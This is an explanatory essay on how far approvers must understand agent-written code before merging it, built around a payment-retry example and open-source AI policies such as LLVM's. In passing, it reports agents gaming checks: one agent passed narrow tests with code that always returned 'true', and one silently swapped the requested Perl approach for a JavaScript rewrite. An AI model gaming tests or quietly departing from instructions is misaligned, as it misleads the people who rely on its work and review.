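# Whether approvers must understand agent-written code before merging it

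## What is a merge approval, and what would it mean to understand the change?

A merge approval is the recorded decision that lets a proposed change into a software team's shared code. The team keeps this code in a repository, which stores the program's files and their edit history. To change the program, a programmer edits a separate copy, called a branch, and then opens a pull request, which shows the edits to colleagues before anyone merges them into the shared code. Until recently, a person had nearly always written those edits, and a colleague with doubts could ask that person about them.

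Coding agents have changed this. These AI systems read a repository, edit files, run commands and can open a pull request themselves. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly count of activity on its platform, reports that more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, began with an agent's first draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives the September total as 110 million. Other ways of counting produce smaller shares. Amplifying (2026), a company that tracks coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests around the start of December and found a visible agent mark on 17.8%. GitHub's totals generally include private repositories, and an agent can draft a change without leaving a visible mark.

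People decide whether to merge each of these changes, either case by case or through a rule they set in advance. Programmers disagree about how much the approver has to understand before approving a change. Part of the disagreement is about what "understand" means and whose understanding counts.

### One change, from request to merge

When a customer checks out at an online shop, the shop's server sends a message to a payment provider, which charges the card and replies that the charge went through. Sometimes no reply arrives in time, so the checkout fails and the customer gives up. A developer at one such shop, the requester, asks a coding agent to stop slow replies from ruining checkouts.

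The agent reads the repository, finds the function that contacts the provider and rewrites it so that it tries again. Cut down to its essentials, the new version looks like this:

```python
def charge(order):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return provider.charge(order.card, order.total)
        except Timeout:
            sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed(order)
```

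The agent also adds to the shop's test suite, the automated checks that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. One new test uses a fake provider that doesn't respond to the first call but responds to the second, and checks that the order ends up paid. Another uses one that never responds, and checks that the shop reports a failed payment. The agent runs these and all the older tests, and they all pass.

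The next step is the pull request, which contains the edited lines and a short description written by the agent. The submitter is the person who puts the change forward under their name. Here, as is often the case, that is the requester, but a developer can also submit a change that a colleague requested. The tests usually run again at this stage, on machines that the whole team trusts. If the agent is GitHub's Copilot, these automated runs wait by default until a person has inspected the changes and pressed a button. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, this is because the runs can have access to secrets such as passwords.

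Reviewers now read as much of the pull request as they choose. GitHub's *About pull request reviews* lists three ways to finish a review: comment without deciding, request changes that the submitter must make before the merge, or approve. The approver is whoever records the approval that lets the pull request merge. After the merge, the retry is part of the shared codebase, and it reaches customers in the shop's next release.

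Some months later, another person will have to repair or extend the payment code, though nobody may know yet who it will be. This later maintainer will work from whatever the others left behind.

### Who holds which role

Four different people might fill these roles in a large company, while one person might fill all of them on a small project. GitHub's rules keep some of the roles separate. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* says that authors cannot approve their own pull requests, and that a person who assigns a task to Copilot cannot approve the resulting pull request. Copilot can review code, but its approvals do not count toward the required number. So if the shop requires one approval, the developer who asked for the retry needs a colleague to approve it.

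These rules apply only where a repository requires approvals, and even there GitHub lets owners and administrators merge without one. Often the only person who examines an agent-written change is the developer who requested it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, report that the developer who invoked the agent was the sole examiner of 40.1% of agent-written pull requests; the corresponding share for human-written ones was 21.5%. They also found that agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the requester counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the requester counts as an author checking their own work. Both classifications are defensible, since the requester did not write the code but did ask for it.

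For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review for 14.6% of them when a person had written the code and for 29.3% when an AI had.

What an approver vouches for also varies between organisations. Approval on GitHub records consent to the merge without specifying the grounds for it. Google's account of its own practice, which predates coding agents, is more explicit. A change there needs up to three kinds of approval. Another engineer marks it "looks good to me" (LGTM) to attest that the code does what its author claims and that other engineers will be able to follow it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone qualified in the programming language confirms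 that the code follows the company's conventions. One reviewer usually gives all three approvals. An author with the right standing can give the last two, but the LGTM must come from someone else.

Google's definition assumes that an author makes claims about the code. In the shop's pull request, the agent wrote both the code and the description. An approver who checks the code against the description is comparing two outputs of the same system, and hasn't yet learned anything about whether the change is what the shop needs.

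### Four levels of understanding

A person can understand the retry in at least four ways, and each of them answers a different question.

Behaviour is what the change does, seen from outside. The shop now tries a failing payment call up to three times and reports a failed payment if the provider never replies. A product manager could know this without reading any code, and the new tests check exactly this behaviour.

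Mechanism is how the change works. The function tries the call up to three times, pausing for one second after the first timeout and two seconds after the second. It retries only after a timeout, so a card that the bank has declined does not get a second attempt. Someone who traces the loop will also notice that after the third failure, the function needlessly waits another four seconds before reporting the problem. This flaw does little harm, but it keeps a customer waiting, and someone who knows the behaviour only in outline would not think to look for it.

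Rationale is why the change takes this form rather than another. The shop's payment code retries in a loop, but it could have used a queue. With a queue, the shop would save the payment as a job, tell the customer that the order is pending, and let a background process charge the card once the provider recovers. A queue can survive a server crash, which the loop cannot, but the loop gives the customer an answer within the same visit and needs no new infrastructure. Either could be right for this shop, and the code doesn't record the comparison. The requester asked for fewer failed checkouts and may never have thought of a queue. Asking authors why they did something a particular way is an ordinary part of review at Google. For agent-written code, the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues analysed describe having to reconstruct the intent themselves.

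Consequences are what the change can break and what it would take to undo the damage. This code can charge a customer twice because it retries after a timeout, which shows only that no reply came. If the request was lost on its way to the provider, nobody has paid and the shop should try again. But if the provider charged the card and its reply was lost, a second attempt charges the card again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop sends with every attempt at the same payment so that the provider can recognise a repeat and return the first result. The agent's code sends no such key, so unless the provider catches duplicates in some other way, some customers will pay two or even three times. The tests still pass because the fake provider never simulates a successful charge followed by a timeout.

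The team could use version control to restore the old function in minutes, but the shop would still have to find out which customers paid twice and refund each of them. An approver who asks only whether the team can reverse the code has therefore not considered how hard it would be to reverse the effects of running it.

In this example, an approver could understand the consequences of the change without first reaching the other levels. A payments specialist who cannot read Python would probably ask about double charges within the first minute, while a fluent programmer could trace the loop, spot the pointless four-second wait and never think of the lost reply. The changed lines show most of the mechanism, but the consequences depend on how networks fail, how the provider handles repeated requests and what else in the shop calls this function, none of which appears in those lines.

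Working reviewers already ask about code at more than one level. A code owner at Google is less concerned with individual lines than with whether the team has the expertise to maintain the code. Rahman and colleagues describe reviewers who see plausible code that passes its tests but are still unsure whether the submitter understands the implementation, whether the stated rationale is reliable, and whether anyone considered the edge cases. The shop's approver could have all of these doubts about a seven-line function.

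### Three claims about who must understand

Arguments over agent-written code tend to slide between three claims that have different costs and guard against different failures.

The every-line claim is that the approver must read the whole change. Microsoft's *Reviewer Guidance*, part of the company's engineering playbook, includes the instruction "Read every line changed." Reviewers who do not follow something should open the surrounding code or ask the author. Google is less strict with code owners, who may leave the details of each line to the engineer who gave the LGTM. The claim is definite, but the amount of reading it requires grows with the volume of code that agents produce. An approver can also read every line without understanding the change. Every line of the retry does what it appears to do, but the danger comes from something missing, and an approver can read all seven lines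 carefully without noticing the omission.

Under the explanation claim, approvers must be able to explain the change, however they came to understand it. A colleague can test this by asking them. The claim resembles the explanation rule, under which nobody may commit or submit code they cannot explain to someone else, though that rule applies first to the submitter. An approver might meet the explanation claim by talking to the requester for ten minutes and looking at only the central function. The claim's weakness is that "explain" has no fixed depth. The shop's approver could explain the loop and the growing pauses perfectly, sincerely believe that this was enough, and approve the double charge. Anyone who adopts the claim has to specify which of the four levels the explanation must reach.

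The some-person claim requires the least of the approver, because it is met if at least one person understands the change. That person may be the requester, a specialist the approver consulted, or the approver. Large organisations already divide knowledge this way, and Google's separate approvals are a formal version of it.

An approver who can explain a change at all four levels also satisfies the some-person claim, but otherwise satisfying one claim does not guarantee satisfying another. Suppose the requester is a payments engineer who has confirmed with the provider that it rejects a second charge for the same order. The approver skims the pull request, trusts the requester and approves. This approval fails the every-line claim and the explanation claim, but it satisfies the some-person claim because the requester understood the change, and no customer pays twice. Suppose instead that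 the requester accepted the agent's work because checkouts stopped failing, and that the approver read every line and found nothing wrong. This approval satisfies the every-line claim, although nobody at the shop knows that a lost reply can lead to a second charge.

In a common variant of that last case, each party relies on the other. The requester expects review to catch the agent's mistakes, and the approver assumes that a requester who put their name to a payment change has thought about payments. The some-person claim protects the shop only if the approver knows who that person is, and the pull request page doesn't prompt anyone to ask. The claim also needs a date, because a payments engineer who understood the retry when it was merged may have left the company by the time a maintainer finds that a customer was charged twice. The maintainer will then have only the code, the agent's description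 and whatever the engineer wrote down.

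## Why do some developers merge agent-written code unread while others refuse?

Some developers would merge the shop's payment retry without opening the file, and several have said publicly that they work this way. Others wouldn't merge it until they could explain it to a colleague. Both positions date from early 2025, and at first they hardly conflicted because they applied to different kinds of software.

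### Vibe coding and the explanation rule

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" on 2 February 2025, according to the timestamp that O'Toole (2025) copied into *Word*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In his short post, reprinted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), Karpathy said he spoke his requests aloud, accepted every change without reading the diff (the display of added and removed lines) and pasted error messages back in without comment. If the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He admitted that the code grew beyond what he could easily follow, and called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

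Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, objected that this blurred a useful distinction. He kept the term for building software with a language model without reviewing the code it writes. His "golden rule" for production-quality code was not to commit anything unless he could explain to somebody else exactly what it does. By this standard, a developer who has reviewed and tested a model's code, and can explain it, is doing ordinary software development.

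Willison writes in one place that the developer must be able to explain what the code does, and a few lines later that they must be able to explain how it works. These are the levels of behaviour and mechanism, respectively. Neither wording covers rationale or consequences, although elsewhere in the essay he counts security, performance and maintainability among a developer's concerns.

He also encouraged vibe coding, within limits. He advised beginners to keep to projects where a bug could not lose anyone money or harm their reputation, take care with passwords and private data, avoid burdening other people's servers, and watch out for services that charge by use without a cap. The shop's retry is a poor candidate because it handles money, needs a secret key to reach the payment provider, and sends that provider extra requests.

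### How Willison came to review less

In his note of 11 October 2025, Willison suspected that working well with agents takes a sense of when close review is unnecessary, which he found "deeply uncomfortable". Later that month, working from his phone, he asked an agent to make SLOCCount, a 2001 program that counts lines of code, run in a web browser using its original Perl code. The page seemed to work, so he wrongly inferred that the agent had followed his instructions and put the result online without reading the code. By his account, he later found that the agent had given up on the Perl and rewritten the program in JavaScript. The mistake harmed nobody, and doing the job properly took him about an hour.

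By May 2026, Willison no longer reviewed every line that agents wrote, even for his production work. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he explains that agents have become very reliable at routine jobs. For example, he is sure that an agent can correctly write an endpoint (an address on a server that other programs can call) that runs a database query and returns the result. He also feels guilty, and asks whether it is responsible to use code in production that he hasn't reviewed.

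Remembering his time managing engineers at larger organisations helps him. If another team handed over an image-resizing service, he would read its documentation, try it on some images and look at the code only if something went wrong. But the comparison also bothers him because an agent, unlike a team, can't answer for its work and has no reputation to protect. He also worries about the "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a safeguard because nothing bad has happened yet. Each unread change that turns out well makes him more likely to trust an agent when he shouldn't.

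He can no longer judge a project by its appearance either. A hundred commits, a polished introduction and thorough tests used to be signs of care, but he can now generate all of them in half an hour. He would rather know that somebody has used the software every day for two weeks.

Willison still partly follows the explanation rule. He can say what the endpoint does without reading its code, and he could probably describe how it works because such endpoints are nearly all alike, but he no longer checks that this one is like the others.

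### Understanding in order to take part

Willison's worry is mostly about whether the code is right. Geoffrey Litt, a design engineer at the software company Notion, thinks there is a better reason to understand it. *Understanding is the new bottleneck* (Litt, 2026) separates understanding to verify from understanding to participate. Verifying ends in a yes or a no, and agents are getting better at doing it themselves. But a project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and a person needs concepts from the existing system to think of what to do next. Someone who lacks them can still accept or reject what the agent offers, but has less and less to contribute. On this view, people would still need to understand a perfectly reliable agent's code, even though they would no longer need to check it.

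After an agent finishes a change, Litt has a tool write an explanation that starts with the background and goal, then walks through the edits in a sensible order. He reads it before the diff. The explanation ends with five questions about the change, and he won't send the code to others until he can answer them. He applies the same rule when he reviews a colleague's code.

When he moved his website to an unfamiliar framework, an agent wrote a script for the move, and after reading it he could say only that it looked about right. So he asked for an interface that carried out the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He felt that this gave him much the same understanding as doing the work by hand, in far less time. But this is one person's impression, and people are not always good judges of their own learning.

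Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, replies to Litt that forgetting is the purpose of abstraction. Nobody writing a phone app keeps the compiler, the operating system and the processor in mind. Haldar thinks a developer needs to understand the right layer in enough detail for the decision at hand. Haldar and Litt disagree less than they seem to. To help design the shop's checkout, a developer has to know that a payment can be in doubt after a timeout and why the team chose a loop instead of a queue. Knowing about the needless four-second wait matters much less. Litt's argument is therefore a stronger case for knowing a change's rationale and consequences than for reading every line.

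### Developers who ship code they have not read

Charlie Kindel, who led teams behind Windows Home Server and Amazon's Alexa Smart Home, reports in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (Kindel, 2026) that he built or upgraded five products in 120 days without seeing a line of code. Most of the recent pull requests to Terminal.Gui, a team project he works on, were merged the same way. Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught a generation of programmers to care about readable code, now barely looks at what his agents write. In a post quoted in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026), he explained that reading "slows the whole process down".

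Peter Steinberger, who created the AI assistant OpenClaw, made more than 6,600 commits in January 2026. The full title of *The creator of Clawd* (2026), an interview with him on the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, includes his words "I ship code I don't read". On his website, steipete, he describes watching the code "stream by", so "unread" can also mean that a developer only glimpsed the code.

In January 2026, Steve Yegge was running Gas Town, his new system for coordinating many coding agents. Within 12 days of its launch, he had merged over 100 pull requests from nearly 50 contributors, adding 44,000 lines "that no human has looked at" (Yegge, 2026). An AI team at StrongDM, a security company, has a rule that people must neither write code nor review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team's software helps manage who may use which services, and Willison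 (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, remarks that security software is the last place he would have expected unreviewed code.

All of these developers still check the code they merge unread. Kindel studies the specification, the automated checks and the running product. McCarthy's team found early on that an agent could pass narrow tests by writing code that always returned "true", so the team began to keep many of its test scenarios outside the codebase.

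Developers who merge agent-written code unread argue first that reading it takes too long. Willison describes a developer who goes from 200 lines a day to 2,000 with agents. A reviewer who reads 400 lines an hour would need five hours a day to check that developer's output, up from half an hour. The reading may also be poor. Kindel considers AI reviewers better than "a tired human skimming their fortieth diff".

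The checks that replace reading also take time and money. According to Goldsmith, Martin sees agents do small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could, but estimates that he is about five times faster overall with all his checks in place. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison calculated that this would come to $20,000 a month and said the method would interest him far less at that price.

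Agents have also improved, so merging their code unread is less risky than it was. McCarthy dates the turning point to an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude, after which long runs of agent work tended to accumulate correct code instead of errors. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, places it in November 2025, with the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Karpathy's post is older than both models, and an early-2025 judgement about unread code is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

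### The comparison with compilers and libraries

Kindel also argues that programmers have always relied on things they do not read. They don't inspect each new processor's design, and few of them look at the machine instructions a compiler produces from their code. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, remembers older programmers who checked those instructions at first and gradually stopped. He expects programmers to gradually stop checking code too, though he still wants a named, accountable person to take part in the testing. Martin knows that trust in compilers took time. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) recounts that he once had to write a filter to correct a faulty compiler's output.

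Critics usually answer that a compiler gives the same output for the same source code, while an agent given the same request twice will probably write two different programs. Böckeler (2025) makes this objection in *I still care about the code*, as does a reader under Kindel's post. But repeatability is a side issue, because it doesn't determine whether the output is correct. Van Doren, in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's storage slots to use for each value. Its output would change every time, but every version would still do what the source code requires. A language model with its randomness switched off would make the same mistakes each time.

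For Van Doren, the important difference between a compiler and an agent is the input. A programming language has semantics, rules that determine what each program must do. Java's fill 892 pages. If a compiled program breaks them, the compiler has a bug, and fixing it helps everyone who uses the compiler. The agent could satisfy the shop's request with a loop or a queue, with or without protection against double charges. Since nobody wrote a rule against double charges, the agent hasn't broken one when a customer pays twice.

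Even compilers preserve only what a language can express. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of cryptographic code that must take the same time for every input, since an attacker could otherwise use timing differences to guess a password. Most languages have no way to require this, so programmers had to bypass the compiler and write assembly code themselves. People who request changes from an agent face this problem far more often, because a few sentences of English leave so much unstated.

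A fuller request narrows the gap. Kindel treats the specification as the real product and the code as a by-product that he can delete and regenerate. Van Doren answers that a specification with exact semantics starts to look like a programming language, so its author is back to writing code. The gap is smallest when an agent translates an existing program, because developers can check the new version's output against the old one's. In a passage that Willison quoted in August 2026, Paul Dix describes a million lines of AI-translated code that now run on millions of developers' machines. The shop has no earlier version that handles lost replies correctly, so it can't check the retry this way.

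A library, a package of code that its makers publish for others to reuse, is a closer comparison. Programmers rely on libraries even though they often lack a formal specification, because maintainers know how a good library works and can repair it, and because thousands of other projects run the same version, so somebody has probably met its worst faults already. The shop's retry is new, and no person wrote it. Its first users will be the shop's own customers, and one of them will be charged twice before anyone discovers the fault. Programmers also install some libraries unread that have no active maintainer and few users, but this is known to cause trouble, so it is a weak precedent for merging more code unread. Böckeler notes that most teams hesitate to merge even routine library upgrades automatically.

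Trail of Bits describes an incident that shows why a maintainer's knowledge matters. When Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, crashed, the developer running it asked Claude for help. Claude attributed the crash to a function that called itself repeatedly, rewrote that function and submitted a long pull request. The maintainer found the explanation plausible, and the rewrite did stop the crash, but it also eliminated the tool's output. The original function had been safe, because its inputs could never make it call itself more than a few times. The real cause was a pair of filenames that differed only in capitalization, which the developer's Mac treated as identical.

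The incident is weaker evidence that someone must read the code. The existing tests failed on the new version, so a rule that blocks failing changes would have stopped the merge without anyone reading it. But the tests could not identify the filenames, which the maintainer found by going back to the original code and debugging the crash.

Willison compares agent-written code to another team's service, which falls somewhere between a library and a fresh change. Perhaps nobody outside the team has used the service yet, but the team knows how it works and will have to repair it if it fails. Someone who requests a change from an agent can accept the same responsibility. If they haven't read the code, they can still apologise for a double charge and refund it, but they will have to learn how the payment function works while customers wait.

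### What a track record would have to show

Defenders of unread merging can accept most of this and still reply with Haldar's argument, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, that engineers have always built dependable things out of undependable parts. On this view, an agent doesn't need fixed semantics or thousands of users, as long as people know how often it fails and on which tasks. Martin describes his own trust this way. He checked the code very carefully at first, and over the months he learned where he could rely on an agent and where he had to add constraints.

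A record of this kind supports trust only in the sort of work it covers. Willison's many correct endpoints are good evidence about the next endpoint but not about a payment retry. The record also supports trust only while the agent stays the same. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Yegge recalled that Gas Town ran well until Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which kept adjusting Gas Town itself instead of starting on the work. Yegge mentions other problems and does not blame the unread code, but months of good results with one model did not carry over to the next.

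The number of changes matters more than people tend to expect. Suppose the shop merges 300 similar agent changes unread and none of them fails. If failures are independent, a 1% failure rate would still produce a clean run that long about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At twenty merges a week, a 1% rate means about ten failures a year. A team might accept that many failures in page layouts but not in payment code.

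Somebody must also have looked for the failures. Willison's SLOCCount page would have counted as a success if he had never gone back to it. The shop's double charges would go unrecorded until a customer complained, and some customers don't check their statements. A team could get a more accurate figure by reading a random sample of changes after the merge, which takes much less work than reading them all.

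Damage that builds up slowly is even harder to count. *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, an undated essay by a programmer named Dave, finds very little data on how well AI-written code holds up over years of maintenance. In an application he had vibe-coded step by step, he found half a dozen variations of the same function. Each made sense by itself, and a record of failed merges would not have included any of them.

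The evidence that defenders have published falls well short of this. Kindel writes that he has demonstrated the quality of his agents' work to himself. Dix can point to millions of machines, which is stronger evidence, but that program had a predecessor to check against. Neither gives a failure rate or compares unread changes with similar ones that somebody read. A count of failures would help with Willison's worry about growing complacent, because a team could use it to decide when to start reading again. But the agent would still have no reputation to lose, so a person would still have to answer for the result.

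### Throwaway tools and code that others depend on

Much of the public disagreement disappears once each side specifies the kind of software it means. Karpathy was writing about weekend projects and Willison about production code, and Willison liked Karpathy's definition of vibe coding. In 2026 Willison still tells people to go ahead and vibe code personal tools whose bugs hurt only their owner, but he still calls the practice irresponsible for software meant for others. In *Agentic Code Quality*, Osmani (2026) examines a list by Guillermo Rauch, who heads the web company Vercel, of situations in which a developer might skip reading the code. Osmani observes that each is essentially a case where the stakes are low.

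In *The Problem with Vibed PRs*, Diallo thinks that, whatever people do in private, anyone who opens a pull request should be able to explain the code, because they are asking someone else to approve and maintain it. He imagines a reviewer who doesn't understand a change and asks the submitter, who doesn't understand it either. The two then have to work out the code together, and the reviewer spends the time that the submitter saved. Some open-source projects have written similar requirements into their rules for contributors.

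The line between private and shared code isn't always clear. Edward Yang maintains tlparse, a program that turns technical logs into web pages. In *Vibe Coding Design Study*, he rates it as generally low-stakes because it changes no data and does nothing irreversible. But engineers all over Meta use it, sometimes to diagnose failures in live systems. New versions reach them automatically, and most don't know how to go back to an old one. Yang once had to withdraw a cosmetic change that coloured the text because it made very long files slow to process. He suggests lowering the stakes before arguing about review, for instance by keeping experimental features separate from the stable version and letting people choose which version to run. A private tool can also cause harm if it leaks a password or floods someone else's server with requests.

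Litt's argument divides the cases differently. A developer who hopes to keep shaping a personal project for years has a reason to understand it even if nobody else ever runs it, while a team has little reason to learn how a prototype works if they will delete it on Friday.

Sorting software by who depends on it narrows the dispute to shared code and routine changes. The remaining dispute covers Kindel's team project, StrongDM's security software and Willison's endpoints, but mostly not the shop's retry. Noqta's summary of Martin's method lists cases in which a person should still read the code, including security-critical paths and financial transactions. Kindel opens the code when something "smells expensive or insecure", which would cover a payment function if somebody noticed the risk.

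## What do open-source projects require of people who submit AI-written code?

An open-source project publishes its code and lets anyone propose changes to it. Its maintainers, who run the project and decide what to merge, may receive a pull request from a stranger, never hear from that person again, and then look after the code for years. Many projects have recently begun to write rules for submitters who use AI. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files devoted to such rules and found that projects created 84 of them in 2026.

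### LLVM's policy, clause by clause

LLVM is a collection of compiler components. The news site It's FOSS lists Rust and Swift among the projects that rely on it. A fault in LLVM can therefore end up in programs whose developers have never heard of LLVM. LLVM's AI policy lets contributors use any tool as long as there is "a human in the loop", and most of the policy specifies what this person has to do.

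LLVM requires contributors to read and review everything a language model generated before they ask anyone else to review it. This includes design proposals, bug reports and review comments as well as code. The rule resembles the claim that approvers must review every line, but it applies to the submitter.

At LLVM, the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for the contribution. Someone who requests code from an agent and submits it therefore counts as the code's author, not as an independent reviewer.

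LLVM also requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work during review. This version of the explanation rule lets the reviewer decide how deep the explanation must go. A reviewer of the shop's payment retry might ask about its mechanism, such as how long the function waits between attempts, or about its consequences, such as what happens when the provider's reply goes missing. If nobody asks about the missing reply, the submitter can comply fully without knowing what would happen.

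LLVM also strongly recommends, but does not require, that contributors write the pull request description themselves, covering the motivation, the approach, the expected impact and anything they are unsure of. Such a description would touch on all four levels of understanding.

Newcomers should start with small changes that they can fully understand. Nobody may use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", which the project sets aside to help newcomers learn the codebase. Contributors should also label work that contains substantial AI-generated material, for instance with an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message.

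LLVM's policy bars agents from acting in the project's spaces without a person's approval. The ban covers GitHub's @claude agent, for example, and review tools that post comments nobody has checked. An agent that opened the retry pull request by itself would break this rule, but a developer could read the same code and submit it. LLVM has made one exception, for a bot that maintains the files used by the build tool Bazel.

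LLVM says these requirements protect its reviewers' time. Under its "golden rule", the benefit of a contribution has to outweigh the effort that reviewers put into it. The policy calls contributions that fail this test "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*. A submitter who understands a change perfectly can therefore still violate the policy if the change is large and of little use.

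### The argument over the policy

LLVM members discuss proposals in public threads, called requests for comments (RFCs), before the project decides on them. For a master's thesis, *Negotiating AI in Open Source Software Communities*, Savva (2026) analysed 195 replies from four RFC threads on AI, posted between May 2024 and February 2026. Protecting reviewers and holding contributors accountable were the most frequent themes, with 26 occurrences each. Savva counted 21 occurrences of understanding the code, excluding the first thread, where it came up too rarely to be counted. These counts depend on one student's reading of the replies, so small differences between them mean little.

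Reid, who drafted the policy, first borrowed much of its text from the Linux distribution Fedora. In *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, the final thread, Reid explains that "owning the contribution" had proved too vague, so the new draft asked contributors to review their work and be ready to answer questions about it. They should never have to say "I don't know, an LLM did it". Reid also wanted to still allow AI use, since most people at a round table at an LLVM developers' meeting had shown interest in it.

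One participant objected that the rule would shut out people who cannot program but want to contribute with AI's help, and that its supporters had to prove it was necessary. Someone replied bluntly in the same thread that much of the world's computing depends on LLVM and that the project doesn't need code from non-programmers. The project, they argued, needs people who can review, teach, and explain why a change that looks correct locally is in the wrong place for the long term. Savva quotes a more sympathetic objection, that ownership results from working together and shouldn't be a condition of entry. Many programmers do learn this way. The advice to start small partly answers this objection, but only for newcomers who can already understand a small change.

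Others thought the policy too lenient. One participant pointed out that LLVM had long discouraged bulk automated changes, even those made with a simple text-replacement script, unless the community approved them first. The participant thought that being too permissive about AI would betray the project's duty of care to its users. In an earlier thread, *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality*, another contributor argued that reviewing AI contributions leaves less time for newcomers. Reviewing a newcomer's work usually takes more effort than the work is worth at first, but some newcomers become maintainers.

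One participant in the final thread also wanted a defined way for an agent that does small, repetitive maintenance to earn an exemption after a trial period in which people checked its output. Others replied that the urgent problem was a wave of pull requests whose submitters did not understand them, and that a later RFC could always make an exception. A later RFC exempted the Bazel bot. Alex, in *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, announced on behalf of LLVM's Project Council that the council had accepted the proposed policy and expected to refine it with experience.

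### What 281 policies ask for

LLVM is an unusually demanding project. Hora and colleagues studied a wider range of projects, starting with the 2,000 most-starred GitHub repositories that had at least 100 commits, were not copies of other projects, and had been active in 2026. They searched dedicated AI policies, contribution guidelines, and files that give instructions to coding agents. They found policies in 245 repositories, or about one in eight, and added 36 well-known projects and organisations, including LLVM and the Linux kernel, for a total of 281.

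The three researchers each classified a third of the policies by hand on six dimensions. To test consistency, two of them independently classified the same 30 policies and agreed on 162 of 180 judgements, or 90%. They would have agreed on some judgements by chance, and the figure combines all six dimensions, so it doesn't measure how reliably they judged any single dimension.

Of the policies studied, 76.2% permit AI-written code, another 7.1% encourage it and 14.9% forbid it. The human contributor is accountable for the submission under 43.4% of the policies, and the rest don't mention accountability.

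The study does not report how many policies require submitters to explain their code. The closest figure it gives is that 67.3% of the policies require a high level of human involvement. The researchers counted a policy as "high" if it required human review, understanding, testing or something similar. A project that only asks submitters to run the tests could therefore be in the same group as one that expects them to explain every line, so the share of policies with an explanation rule must be smaller than 67.3%.

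Policies differ in how much understanding they require. Rust Analyzer, a tool that helps code editors interpret Rust code, requires a human "who understands the work produced by AI". PostHog, which makes analytics software, tells contributors to understand their code, test it and be ready to explain it. But contributors to gemini-voyager, an add-on for Google's Gemini chatbot, don't have to fully understand every line an agent generated. Only nine of the 281 policies explicitly accept medium or low involvement.

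Projects that do ask for an explanation also disagree about what it should cover. In two policies quoted in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), contributors to Docusaurus, a website builder, should be able to explain every line, while contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must be able to explain, without help from AI, what their changes do and how they interact with the rest of the system. The shop's developer could satisfy Docusaurus's rule by explaining the seven lines of the retry. Under Ghostty's rule, the developer would also have to explain how those lines interact with the rest of the system, where the double charge comes from.

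That paper is the smaller predecessor of the study of 281 policies. It covered 118 policies from 1,000 repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI and 74% required a human in the loop. Hora and colleagues compare the 78% with the 83.3% that permitted or encouraged AI in their later study, and see no move towards restriction. The comparison is loose because the later sample included less popular projects, added some projects by hand and used different categories. The apparent fall in required human involvement, from 74% to 67.3%, is equally weak evidence that projects are relaxing their rules.

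*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) comes closer to counting the projects that require contributors to understand their code. Robles and German collected policies from 209 projects, had Anthropic's Claude Code fill in a form about each one, and then checked every result by hand. In their classification, 42 projects prohibit AI contributions and 34 "regulate" them, and all 34 of the regulating projects require contributors to understand what they submit. This is partly a result of the classification, since requiring understanding is much of what defines the group. Some of the more permissive projects also ask for understanding, so 34 is a minimum. Half of the material came from a list that volunteers had compiled for its variety, so it is a poor basis for estimating how common such rules are.

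### Duties on submitters and duties on approvers

Nearly all of these rules apply to the submitter. Robles and German note that most policies focus only on the contributor. LLVM's does too, except that reviewers who use a language model to draft comments must check them before posting. It sets no standard for how much of a change a reviewer must understand before approving it.

Some projects also hold maintainers responsible. The policy of uv, a Python package manager, makes contributors responsible for the code they publish and maintainers responsible for the code they merge and release. This rule determines who is responsible for a fault, but not what anyone must know beforehand. Under such a rule, the shop's approver would be responsible for the double charges but would not have been required to understand how they could happen.

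SciActive, another project that Robles and German examined, has a policy that refers to users' implicit trust that the maintainers understand the code. SciActive gives this as a reason to refuse all AI contributions, so it doesn't have to decide how well a maintainer should understand one before merging it.

Robles and German propose principles for maintainers and submitters. Maintainers should evaluate each contribution directly. They may use AI to summarise it or flag problems, but the decision must reflect their own assessment. Submitters should supply enough reasons, evidence and tests for maintainers to trust the change, even if the maintainers do not understand every part of it. This is close to the some-person claim, because the approver may rely on the submitter's understanding if there is good reason to trust it.

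When an AI policy sets no requirements for approvers, the project's ordinary review rules still apply, and some are strict, like Microsoft's instruction to read every changed line. GitHub's rules on whose approval counts do not cover what the approver knows. Robles and German found five projects, including Ghostty, that exempt trusted maintainers from the AI rules and let them use AI at their own discretion. When one of those maintainers submits agent-written code, the AI policy does not require even the submitter to understand it.

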